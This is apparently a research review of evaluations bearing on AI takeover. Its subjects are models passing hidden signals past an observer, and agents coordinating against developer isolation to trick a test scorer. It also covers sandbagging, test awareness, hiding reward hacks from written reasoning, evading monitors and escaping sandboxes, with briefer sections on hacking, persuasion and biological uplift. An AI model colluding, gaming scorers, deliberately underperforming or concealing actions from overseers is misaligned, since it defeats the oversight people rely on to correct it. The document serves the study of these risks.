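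Seven models played the game on 300 pairs of words. When senders could write anything, five models succeeded on more than 90% of pairs, often by stating which word was the target. The researchers then told senders to hide the signal from an observer, and counted any attempt that the observer flagged as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 92% of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash on 64%, and the other five models on between 5% and 39%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored poorly mainly because it kept revising its plan until it ran out of space.

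Three different models could also read each other's hidden signals, though less reliably, succeeding on 40–83% of pairs. These figures overstate their general success rate, because the researchers used only 30 pairs on which all three had already succeeded with their own copies.

This is closer to coordination against human interests, since the sender has to conceal something. But the researchers told both copies about the game, and each signal only had to distinguish between two words. The observer was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that looked for obvious signs, and some of the signals were fairly crude, such as an acrostic spelling "TARGET". The experiment shows that one model could pass a simple hidden signal on request. It is much harder to tell whether copies would do so unprompted or could agree on a plan this way. This matters partly because many proposals for supervising advanced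 AI have AI systems check each other, and collusion could defeat those checks.

### Collusion between rival models

Most experiments on collusion between models concern prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work by Fish and colleagues on "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms charge above competitive prices without being designed to collude.

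*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether this happens when the sellers use different models. Four sellers, each run by the cheapest model from one of four providers, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each and measured what share of a monopoly's extra profit the sellers captured. The share was 72–79% in markets with only Claude or only Gemini and 24% in markets with only DeepSeek. Markets with only GPT captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly price.

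Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. Lee's mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Other differences between sellers may matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that unequal access to market data makes collusion harder to sustain, because a seller who cannot tell when a rival has cut its price cannot credibly threaten to retaliate.

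Pricing games are weak evidence about whether two AIs would make a deal against the interests of both their owners and keep to it for years, as they have to in *AI 2027*. The agents in these experiments harm customers, who pay too much, but each agent is doing what its owner wants, which is to make money.

*Colosseum* (2026) makes two distinctions that would be useful in a closer test. It separates collusion that researchers prompt from collusion that arises unprompted, and agents that only talk about colluding from agents whose actions achieve it. The second distinction matters because an evaluator who read only the agents' messages could mistake an ineffective plot for a dangerous one.

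### Large teams of agents

Teams help most when a job splits into independent parts. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *n* workers can speed it up by at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). However many workers are added, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold when *p* is 0.9, or twofold when *p* is 0.5. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared teams of agents with this limit on programming tasks and found that highly parallel work generally gained most, as the law predicts.

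A million copies of an AI system could search for software flaws or send fraudulent emails at enormous scale, but they would gain much less speed on tasks where each step depends on the last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that most economically relevant tasks can be split up, but adds that most of the existing systems it reviewed needed little coordination.

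In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which agents had to deal with each other more directly. It found that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle when they have to act as long-lived peers. In one experiment, described in *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, 45 agents shared a forum and looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. A team running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266, and one running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from teamwork, because Mythos Preview is also much better at hacking.

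*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes another experiment, in which several agents had conflicting instructions for the same codebase. The agents proposed and ran a tournament to decide whose version to keep, and the losers then gave up on what their users had asked for. This was a sensible way to end a deadlock, but the agents settled the conflict among themselves, against the interests of some of their users.

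The largest known cases of coordination against developers' rules were accidents. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the best documented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They were mostly looking for a way to trick the scorer of a hacking test, often because their own tasks were impossible.

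The agents organised themselves within days. One agent sent hundreds of assignments and told others to recruit volunteers. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared equipment, and after cases of mistaken identity they began to sign messages cryptographically. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of completing their task but give the group useful information, which a lone agent would have no reason to do. METR's investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

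The group was far from efficient. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. Some agents refused to take part. By 13 July the group had not found a general way to trick the scorer, and it had put much of its effort into evading a check that OpenAI had never switched on. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped.

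A similar case gives more reason to doubt that coordination helps agents. In May and June, agents in another OpenAI evaluation used a German programming wiki to share answers and timings. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, reconstructed the episode from 14,591 page revisions and estimated that it involved 800 to 1,400 runs. The agents converged on shared message formats within a day. But across 510 groups, Lütje found no robust link between coordinating more and making more documented progress. The archive does not record whether answers were correct, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

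Although neither group was trying to take power, both show that agents can start to coordinate at scale even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. Laboratory experiments on prices or word games could not have established this.

None of these experiments tests whether an AI can recruit people, because all the team members are AIs. A test of recruitment would have to measure whether an agent can divide a job among several people, pay them, check their work and keep them from discovering what they are contributing to. Evaluators could run such a test with paid volunteers and a harmless secret objective.

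### What developers test

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluated collusion between agents and found that the risk rose with a model's capability and that colluding agents could do substantially more than isolated ones. It also acknowledged that its agents could take only a limited range of actions, which may not reflect what real agents could do.

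OpenAI has the most obvious reason to test for coordination. The safety overview in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model has reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it summarises results on alignment, monitoring and resistance to misuse. It mentions no coordination test or threshold, though a threshold could still appear elsewhere in the card or in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

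After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a new evaluation that tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The evaluation is a good test of one cause of the attack, but a model working alone can stay within scope more easily than one that hundreds of other agents are asking for help. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which addresses the influence of other agents more directly.

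### Whether general ability is enough

Developers could defend not testing coordination separately by arguing that it follows from general ability. An agent that can plan a long project, write clear instructions and predict what others will do already has most of what teamwork requires. Some evidence supports this. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations of models and team structures and found that more intelligent models did better in every structure. Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that teams work only if the underlying model is capable enough. On this view, an evaluator can measure one agent's general ability and assume that many copies will coordinate about as well as people of similar ability.

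The argument is reasonable for ruling out danger from weak models but much less useful for strong ones, because the same studies also found that the wrong kind of coordination makes teams perform worse and that adding agents does not reliably help. Among the open-weight models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested, size did not predict success. An evaluator who assumed good coordination would be cautious but could not tell which models needed extra safeguards.

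Training is a bigger problem for the argument. OpenAI believes that its agents began communicating without authorisation because they generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. If so, two models of equal general ability could differ greatly in how readily their copies coordinate, and a change in training could make copies coordinate more readily without affecting any single-agent score.

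Evaluators could give the same hard task to 500 isolated agents and to 500 agents with a communication channel they are told not to use, with equal computing power for both groups. The share of agents that used the channel would be evidence of their propensity to coordinate against instructions. A third group that is allowed to communicate would show how much coordination adds to what the agents can do.

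## Concealment and awareness of being tested

Nearly every takeover account requires the AI to hide its aims or actions until people can no longer stop it. Unlike the other capabilities, concealment affects how far evaluators can trust every other test. A model that is good at both hacking and concealment, for example, could fail hacking tests on purpose. Low scores on replication, coordination or AI research are therefore reassuring only if the model was trying to do well.

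### Ability and inclination

Evaluators use several terms for parts of this problem. Each term can refer to a model's abilities or its tendencies.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence of ability | Evidence of inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Discovering and using facts about its own setting | It finds and edits its own settings when a task requires it | It looks for signs of a test when nobody has asked it to |
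| Stealth | Getting round oversight without arousing suspicion | It completes a forbidden task unnoticed when told to | It hides an action from reviewers without being told to |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people because this serves an aim | It writes a false report that people believe when told to | It lies about its own actions unprompted |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately underperforming on a test | It lowers its score unnoticed when told to | It lowers its score unprompted |

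Situational awareness is not itself a form of concealment, but a model needs it to know when to hide something and from whom.

### Why low scores are ambiguous

A model cannot fake a high score on a hard task without cheating, but a low score can mean either that it is unable to do the task or that it deliberately failed. If a model succeeds at a rate *p* when it tries but deliberately fails a share *s* of its attempts, evaluators will observe a success rate of *p*(1 − *s*). For example, a model that could succeed 80% of the time but deliberately fails 90% of its attempts will score 8%.

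Giving a model repeated attempts helps catch occasional sandbagging, but not consistent sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any one of 75 attempts. If its attempts were independent, the model in the example would have a 1 − 0.92⁷⁵, or about 99.8%, chance of succeeding at least once. To hide its ability, it would have to fail every time, which takes the consistency that *Catastrophic sabotage* describes.

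### Evidence on sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, both when testers ask for it and when they don't. When told to, models can lower their scores on dangerous tasks without doing worse on harmless ones, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. AISI found in 2025 that even open-weight models several generations behind the best could do this.

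The institute tried to catch sandbagging with a monitor, which reads the model's answers and written reasoning, and a deception probe, a classifier that looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as tasks got harder. Both became less accurate with a larger model on a complex task that involved using tools. One likely reason is that models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, the ones that matter most for assessing danger, and it is difficult to tell genuine mistakes from deliberate ones.

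*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety testing, suggests an easier check, which is to compare a model's performance on related harmless and dangerous tasks. Related skills usually improve together, so if a model does well at ordinary biology but badly at dangerous biology, the gap needs explaining. The sandbagging AISI described would produce this gap because it doesn't affect harmless tasks. A more careful model could hide the gap by underperforming on harmless tasks too, but it would then look less useful to its developer.

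AISI also searched for spontaneous sandbagging by running an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. If the transcripts were independent, zero cases in 2,700 would imply, with 95% confidence, that the monitor would flag fewer than about 0.11% of runs. But if the monitor caught only one case in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1.1%, and nobody knows how many cases it would miss. AISI says that models may be sandbagging in ways its monitors cannot detect.

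In Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, by contrast, several models sandbagged to avoid "unlearning", the removal of a skill by further training, although the researchers had given them no goal to protect. The two findings are compatible because Apollo built a situation in which doing well would lead to unlearning, whereas AISI searched through ordinary tests. But a real dangerous capability evaluation can resemble Apollo's situation, since a high score may lead the developer to restrict or retrain the model.

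AISI's result, published in December 2025, may be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If the underperformance is deliberate, it is the kind of case that AISI looked for and did not find, and it occurs in safety research, the same work that the model in *Catastrophic sabotage* corrupts.

### Google DeepMind's inability argument

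Google DeepMind built a set of tests to support an explicit argument that a model could not conceal serious sabotage. Phuong and colleagues introduced the tests in 2025, and Google summarises the reasoning in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned model would most plausibly cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.
2. To do any of these, it would need at least basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans.
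3. A model that does badly on the tests lacks at least one of the two.
4. Such a model is therefore very unlikely to cause severe harm in these ways, whatever its aims.

The argument covers the sabotage route that METR's two precursors leave out. It doesn't require Google to show that the model has good intentions, which is much harder. Because the harm requires both abilities, Google only has to show that the model lacks one of them.

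In "Max Tokens", one of the 11 situational awareness challenges, a setting severely limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, but the task needs a longer answer. The agent can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes its own configuration.

The stealth challenges give the agent a devious objective that it must achieve without raising suspicion. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the agent works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so an agent scores best by understanding the checks and exploiting them.

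In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges for which Google gives results. Google ran most models 50 times and tested a version of Gemini 3 Pro slightly earlier than the one it released. The scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, but clearly higher on two situational awareness challenges and much lower on one stealth challenge. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold.

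The argument affected Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but they relied on evidence of inability, replying that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

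That reliance has become harder to sustain. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the next model, Google reported gains on its research and misalignment tests but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

Inconsistent performance is more reassuring for concealment than for replication. An agent that fails to rent a server can often try again, but an agent caught sabotaging an experiment may not get another chance. If a plan takes 30 covert actions and each has an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all 30 go unnoticed is about 21%. This reassurance depends on people responding when they catch something, which the oversight committee in *AI 2027* fails to do.

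### Whether failure on the tasks shows inability

The case for Google's third premise is that the tasks are easier than real sabotage. An agent that cannot get past occasional automated checks in a made-up support job will probably not deceive a team of expert engineers for months. If every proxy task were easier than the real step in every respect, failing the task would be strong evidence that an agent could not do the real step.

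But some of the tasks may be harder than real sabotage. "Strategic Rule Breaking" requires an agent to work out an unfamiliar checking system and get close to the best possible score. A model sabotaging research might only need to leave one bug that looks like an honest mistake, in code that its reviewers are too busy to read closely. Google's premise that a model needs top human-level ability at stealth is plausible only where reviewers are careful.

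The large drop on one stealth challenge is another reason for caution. Gemini 3 Pro was generally more capable than its predecessors, so its much lower score suggests that the challenge measures something besides stealth, perhaps a quirk of the agent software or a difference in how the model interpreted its instructions. Google sampled transcripts to look for broken tasks and sandbagging, and found no sandbagging.

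That check is least reliable for the models it is meant to detect, because a model with excellent stealth could fail a stealth test on purpose and hide that it had done so.

A developer could reply that models get better at stealth gradually, so evaluators who test often enough will see a model that is fairly good at hiding things but not yet good enough to hide that from them. This is reasonable if progress is in fact gradual and there is a margin between the warning level and the dangerous one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets such margins, which it calls alert thresholds, but only for its most serious category of risk. It places stealth and situational awareness in a new, lower category called "Tracked Capability Levels".

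Under the framework, once a model reaches the level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, considering the model's inclinations, its capabilities and Google's defences against it. If internal use would otherwise be too risky, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It may also accept a model that is very unlikely to have the harmful inclinations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes this broader approach, with a general assessment of loss-of-control risk and a separate alignment assessment alongside the capability levels.

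At that point the argument changes from claiming that the model cannot conceal sabotage to claiming that it probably would not try, and that people would notice if it did. The evidence that it would not try comes largely from tests that a model may recognise, and whether people would notice depends on monitors.

### When models recognise tests

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an attempt to directly measure models' inclination to scheme. An automated auditor gave Gemini models simulated jobs with opportunities for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios, or up to 8% when the auditor was trying to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also showed noticeably more reasoning about scheming than Gemini 2.5 models.

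Gemini sometimes correctly recognised that it was being tested. It then usually acted more safely, though occasionally the recognition led it to misbehave. This makes the 2–3% misbehaviour rate hard to interpret. If a model recognised half the scenarios as tests and never misbehaved in those, its rate in the other half would be 4–6%, and that half is better evidence of how it would act in real work. If recognition made the model misbehave more, its rate in the unrecognised scenarios would be lower than the overall rate.

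Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a model that knows it is being tested may still do its best. But its score can drop even if it isn't trying to deceive, as may have happened with Claude Fable 5.2 in the vending machine simulation.

Evaluators mostly detect test awareness by reading what models write. Google's staff found subtle signs in Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts that it knew its environment was artificial. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* points out that remarks about being tested could become more common as models get better at recognising tests, then decline once models are also capable enough not to mention it. Fewer remarks would look like progress, though awareness might still be increasing.

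Training can produce a similar effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of the Gemini 4 Argon report in which Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, where rewards put pressure on the written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Similarly, if developers trained models not to talk about being tested, the models could notice tests without mentioning them.

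### Monitoring becomes less reliable

Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI warned that monitorability could decline. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

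凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports an experiment that measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

This bears on one of Google's arguments. In 2025 Google rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. It concluded that the written reasoning was accurate for tasks "where reasoning is necessary". That conclusion covers fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is another company's model, but there is little reason to expect that only one developer's models will have this ability.

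AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so this is evidence only of ability, and AISI gives no figures for how often models omit content this way in normal use. Developers may not test for this ability at all. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any later model tested by October 2026. Nobody knew how well it could do this when Google released it, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

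A third experiment tested stealth more directly. Researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%.

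The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better estimate of ability, since the 16% partly reflects the model's inclination to refuse. Neither is a good estimate for the public product, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

Most reassuringly, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A takeover attempt would presumably involve many such actions, and a monitor that also read the model's reasoning might catch more of the simple escapes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. A model that fails Google's stealth tasks today is probably unable to hide a long, complicated operation from people watching for one. There is much weaker evidence that it would be unable to hide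 a single act of sabotage that takes a few ordinary-looking steps.

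## Hacking, persuasion, political strategy and physical force

An AI that can copy itself, coordinate and hide has a good chance of surviving, but it doesn't yet have power over anyone. In the takeover accounts, AIs get that power by breaking into computer systems, winning people over, outmanoeuvring governments and threatening or using force. Evaluators have concentrated on testing hacking and biology, and they built most of those tests to measure how much a model would help a human criminal or terrorist.

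### Hacking

Clymer's AI and Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares' scenario, both have to defeat their developers' security. In most of the other accounts, hacking is one of several ways to get money, machines or weapons.

One of AISI's two measures of hacking is a "narrow" suite of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, each with an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task at which the best models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

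Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well that the suite could barely measure their abilities. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fairly low limit that keeps results comparable over time.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A later version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts and also solved "Cooling Tower", a range built around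 industrial equipment, in three of ten.

Newer models have improved mainly at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes a test in which the model must turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, though the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. In another test, models had to find flaws in open-source software themselves. Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of trials, no better than its predecessors, but it gained full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the public evidence on Mythos Preview, with a real jump in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding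 them.

An AI acting for itself would need more abilities than these tests measure. AISI's ranges give the agent network access at the start, have no active defenders, and don't penalize the agent for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. It plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Some scores may also be too high, since AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. There is also evidence from outside the ranges, because models have broken into real companies' systems during tests.

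### One hacking score under two threat models

The significance of a score of six out of ten on "The Last Ones" depends on who is using the model. Suppose a criminal gang already has money, a list of victims and stolen passwords that get it into their networks, but is short of skilled hackers. The model makes up for that shortage. If the gang uses it to attack 100 companies as poorly defended as the range, it can expect to take over about 60 of them, and the 40 failures do it little harm, so the score is alarming under a misuse threat model.

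Now suppose the same model is running inside its developer and tries to set up a rogue deployment. It has only one target, which employs security staff, so its main problem is avoiding attention. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 3% chance of alerting someone who would act on it, the model would complete them all unnoticed about 38% of the time. Multiplying by the 60% success rate gives about a 23% chance of succeeding undetected. A gang could profit from attacks with those odds, but a developer might retrain or delete a model that failed.

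The score can also understate the danger from a model running inside the company that developed it. Such a model may already have legitimate access to the company's code and computers, so it could skip many of the 32 steps. It might also have months to wait for someone to leave a password in a file. AISI's attempts end after 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving at that point.

An escaped model that breaks into other people's computers to find somewhere to run is in a position more like the gang's, because it can try many targets and a low success rate may be enough. If 1% of attempts succeeded, 5,000 attempts would get it into about 50 networks.

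| | Criminal gang | Model inside its developer | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | Money, targets and a way in | Legitimate access to some systems | As much skilled labour as it can find computers to run |
| Main bottleneck | Skilled hackers | Avoiding attention | Money and machines |
| Time available | Days or weeks per victim | Possibly months | Until defenders find its copies |
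| Cost of a failed attempt | Usually low | Possibly the end of the plan | Usually low, but it may expose other copies |
| Meaning of six out of ten | Serious danger to weakly defended companies | Weak evidence either way | More than enough against weak targets |

Safeguards also affect the two readings differently. When the public version of Mythos 5.1, called Claude Fable 5.1, receives a request that looks like hacking, Anthropic's classifiers usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. This is a good argument about misuse of the public product, but it doesn't apply to a copy running on stolen hardware, which would have no classifiers. The score without safeguards is therefore the relevant one for takeover.

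Anthropic divides hacking ability into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives useful technical help but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself, develops new methods of attack and adapts to stay inside the systems it has entered. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says it is getting closer to Tier 2. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which protections a model needs before wide release, but Tier 2 also describes fairly well the hacking ability a rogue AI would need.

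### Persuasion

The persuasion that takeover accounts require ranges from a slight nudge in *Catastrophic sabotage* to ordinary lobbying in *AI 2027*. In all of these accounts, particular people do something for the AI, often over months.

The best-known experiment measured how conversations with AI models change people's political opinions, which is much easier to test. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Science published the study in December 2025, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*.

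The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. One month after the first experiment, 36–42% of the effect remained. GPT-4o had moved people by about ten points in that experiment, so roughly four points lasted.

The study also tested what makes a model persuasive:

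- Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points.
- Two versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in the training they received after the initial stage, were 3.5 points apart.
- Information about the individual participant added only about 0.4 points.
- Telling a model to offer facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, which was more than any of the psychological strategies achieved.

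These results are some evidence against the idea that a larger model will become irresistibly persuasive by learning each person's weaknesses. But many of the factual claims were wrong. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's statements were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use a lot of information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

In a nine-minute chat with a stranger, a model faces no consequences for making false claims. An AI adviser that talked to the same official every day would risk much more by making them, because the official would discover some of the errors. The method that worked best in the experiment might therefore work badly over months. But a year of good advice would earn a kind of trust that a short chat can't, so the experiment could also underestimate what a patient AI could do.

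Participants also risked nothing by shifting their opinions ten points on a slider, whereas an employee who copies a confidential file risks their career. The study reports averages, but an AI that needs accomplices can look for unusual people. If one person in 1,000 would do what it asked, it could find 50 accomplices by approaching 50,000 people, as long as it avoided the many who would report it. An average effect of ten points provides almost no information about how many people would comply.

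In a closer test, researchers would give volunteers an AI adviser for several months and secretly instruct it to steer them towards one decision that costs them money. The researchers could compare these volunteers' choices with those of people whose adviser had no such instruction, and measure whether trust grew or collapsed. The volunteers would have to agree beforehand to some unspecified deception.

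Anthropic tests longer campaigns, but against simulated people. In its September evaluation, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training against harmful requests ran two social media operations, each lasting several simulated weeks. One aimed to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other to inflame divisions within a country. The model had to adapt when the environment banned accounts and limited how often it could post. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5.

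Both scenarios are about misuse, since a person assigns the goal. But Anthropic's upper tier for manipulation requires abilities that a takeover would also need, including building relationships, exploiting trust and changing beliefs over a long period with less than 10% human oversight. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for that tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's maximum and other copies of Claude played the targets. That is fair, since tests on simulated voters cannot show whether real voters would come to trust the model, but the part of the definition most relevant to takeover remains untested.

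Reaching an audience is another obstacle. Carter Musheno, writing for CSIS, points out that AI can produce propaganda but does not supply the trusted audience that makes it effective. An escaped AI would have to build an audience, whereas the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had agreed to talk to an AI, and Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gets its audience from its developer.

### Political and military strategy

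In almost every account of takeover, the AI needs strategic skill, meaning the ability to choose whom to influence, in what order, and how to respond when others react. Developers give this skill much less attention than hacking. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has sections on hacking, influence campaigns, covert actions and the model's welfare, but none on political or military strategy. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report lists six areas of testing, and strategy is not among them either.

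Board games can test strategy directly. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a known set of players, while Agent-5 has to deal with people who can change the rules, including by switching it off.

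Other evidence is indirect and mixed. The biology and chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very strong at choosing scenarios, planning covert operations and logistics. Yet Anthropic lists poor strategic judgement among the weaknesses that keep the model below its higher biological threshold. These findings may not conflict, since the first concerns planning an operation whose general aim is already set, and the second concerns judging which scientific approach is worth pursuing.

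Anthropic's card reproduces METR's findings on the same model. They fit the pattern of earlier models, which did best where success was easy to measure. Politics might therefore be difficult for the model, since political feedback is slow and ambiguous. A lobbyist may wait two years to learn whether a strategy worked, and even then may not know why. This is a reason to expect political strategy to lag behind hacking, but it provides limited comfort, because human politicians get the same kind of feedback.

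An AI may have to rely on human armies, so its military strategy often depends on how much influence it has over the people in command. The US Defense Department requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Musheno of CSIS recommends that independent evaluators test whether that judgment remains meaningful when AI ranks the threats, proposes the options and shortens the time to decide.

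A wargame could test this by having groups of officers handle a simulated crisis with an AI adviser. In half the groups, the adviser would have secret instructions to push for rearmament, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do. The difference between the two halves' decisions would measure the adviser's influence. An ordinary wargame in which models play the countries would be less useful, because it leaves out the human commanders the AI has to persuade.

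### Biological weapons

*AI 2027*, Clymer's story, and Yudkowsky and Soares' book all include engineered pathogens. Developers test models heavily for biological skills, but mostly to find out what a person could do with a model's help.

Anthropic defines its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by how much a model could help people. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

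Models do very well on tests of knowledge. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used a leading model to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. Models help less clearly with laboratory work. In a trial cited by Musheno, 153 people attempted a multistage laboratory task, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed it. But the institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at some difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

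These results don't apply directly to an AI acting alone. In a trial with novices, the participant does the physical work, the researchers provide the laboratory, and the AI contributes expertise. An AI acting alone would have the expertise but would need a robotic laboratory, a paid contractor or a willing accomplice to provide the rest.

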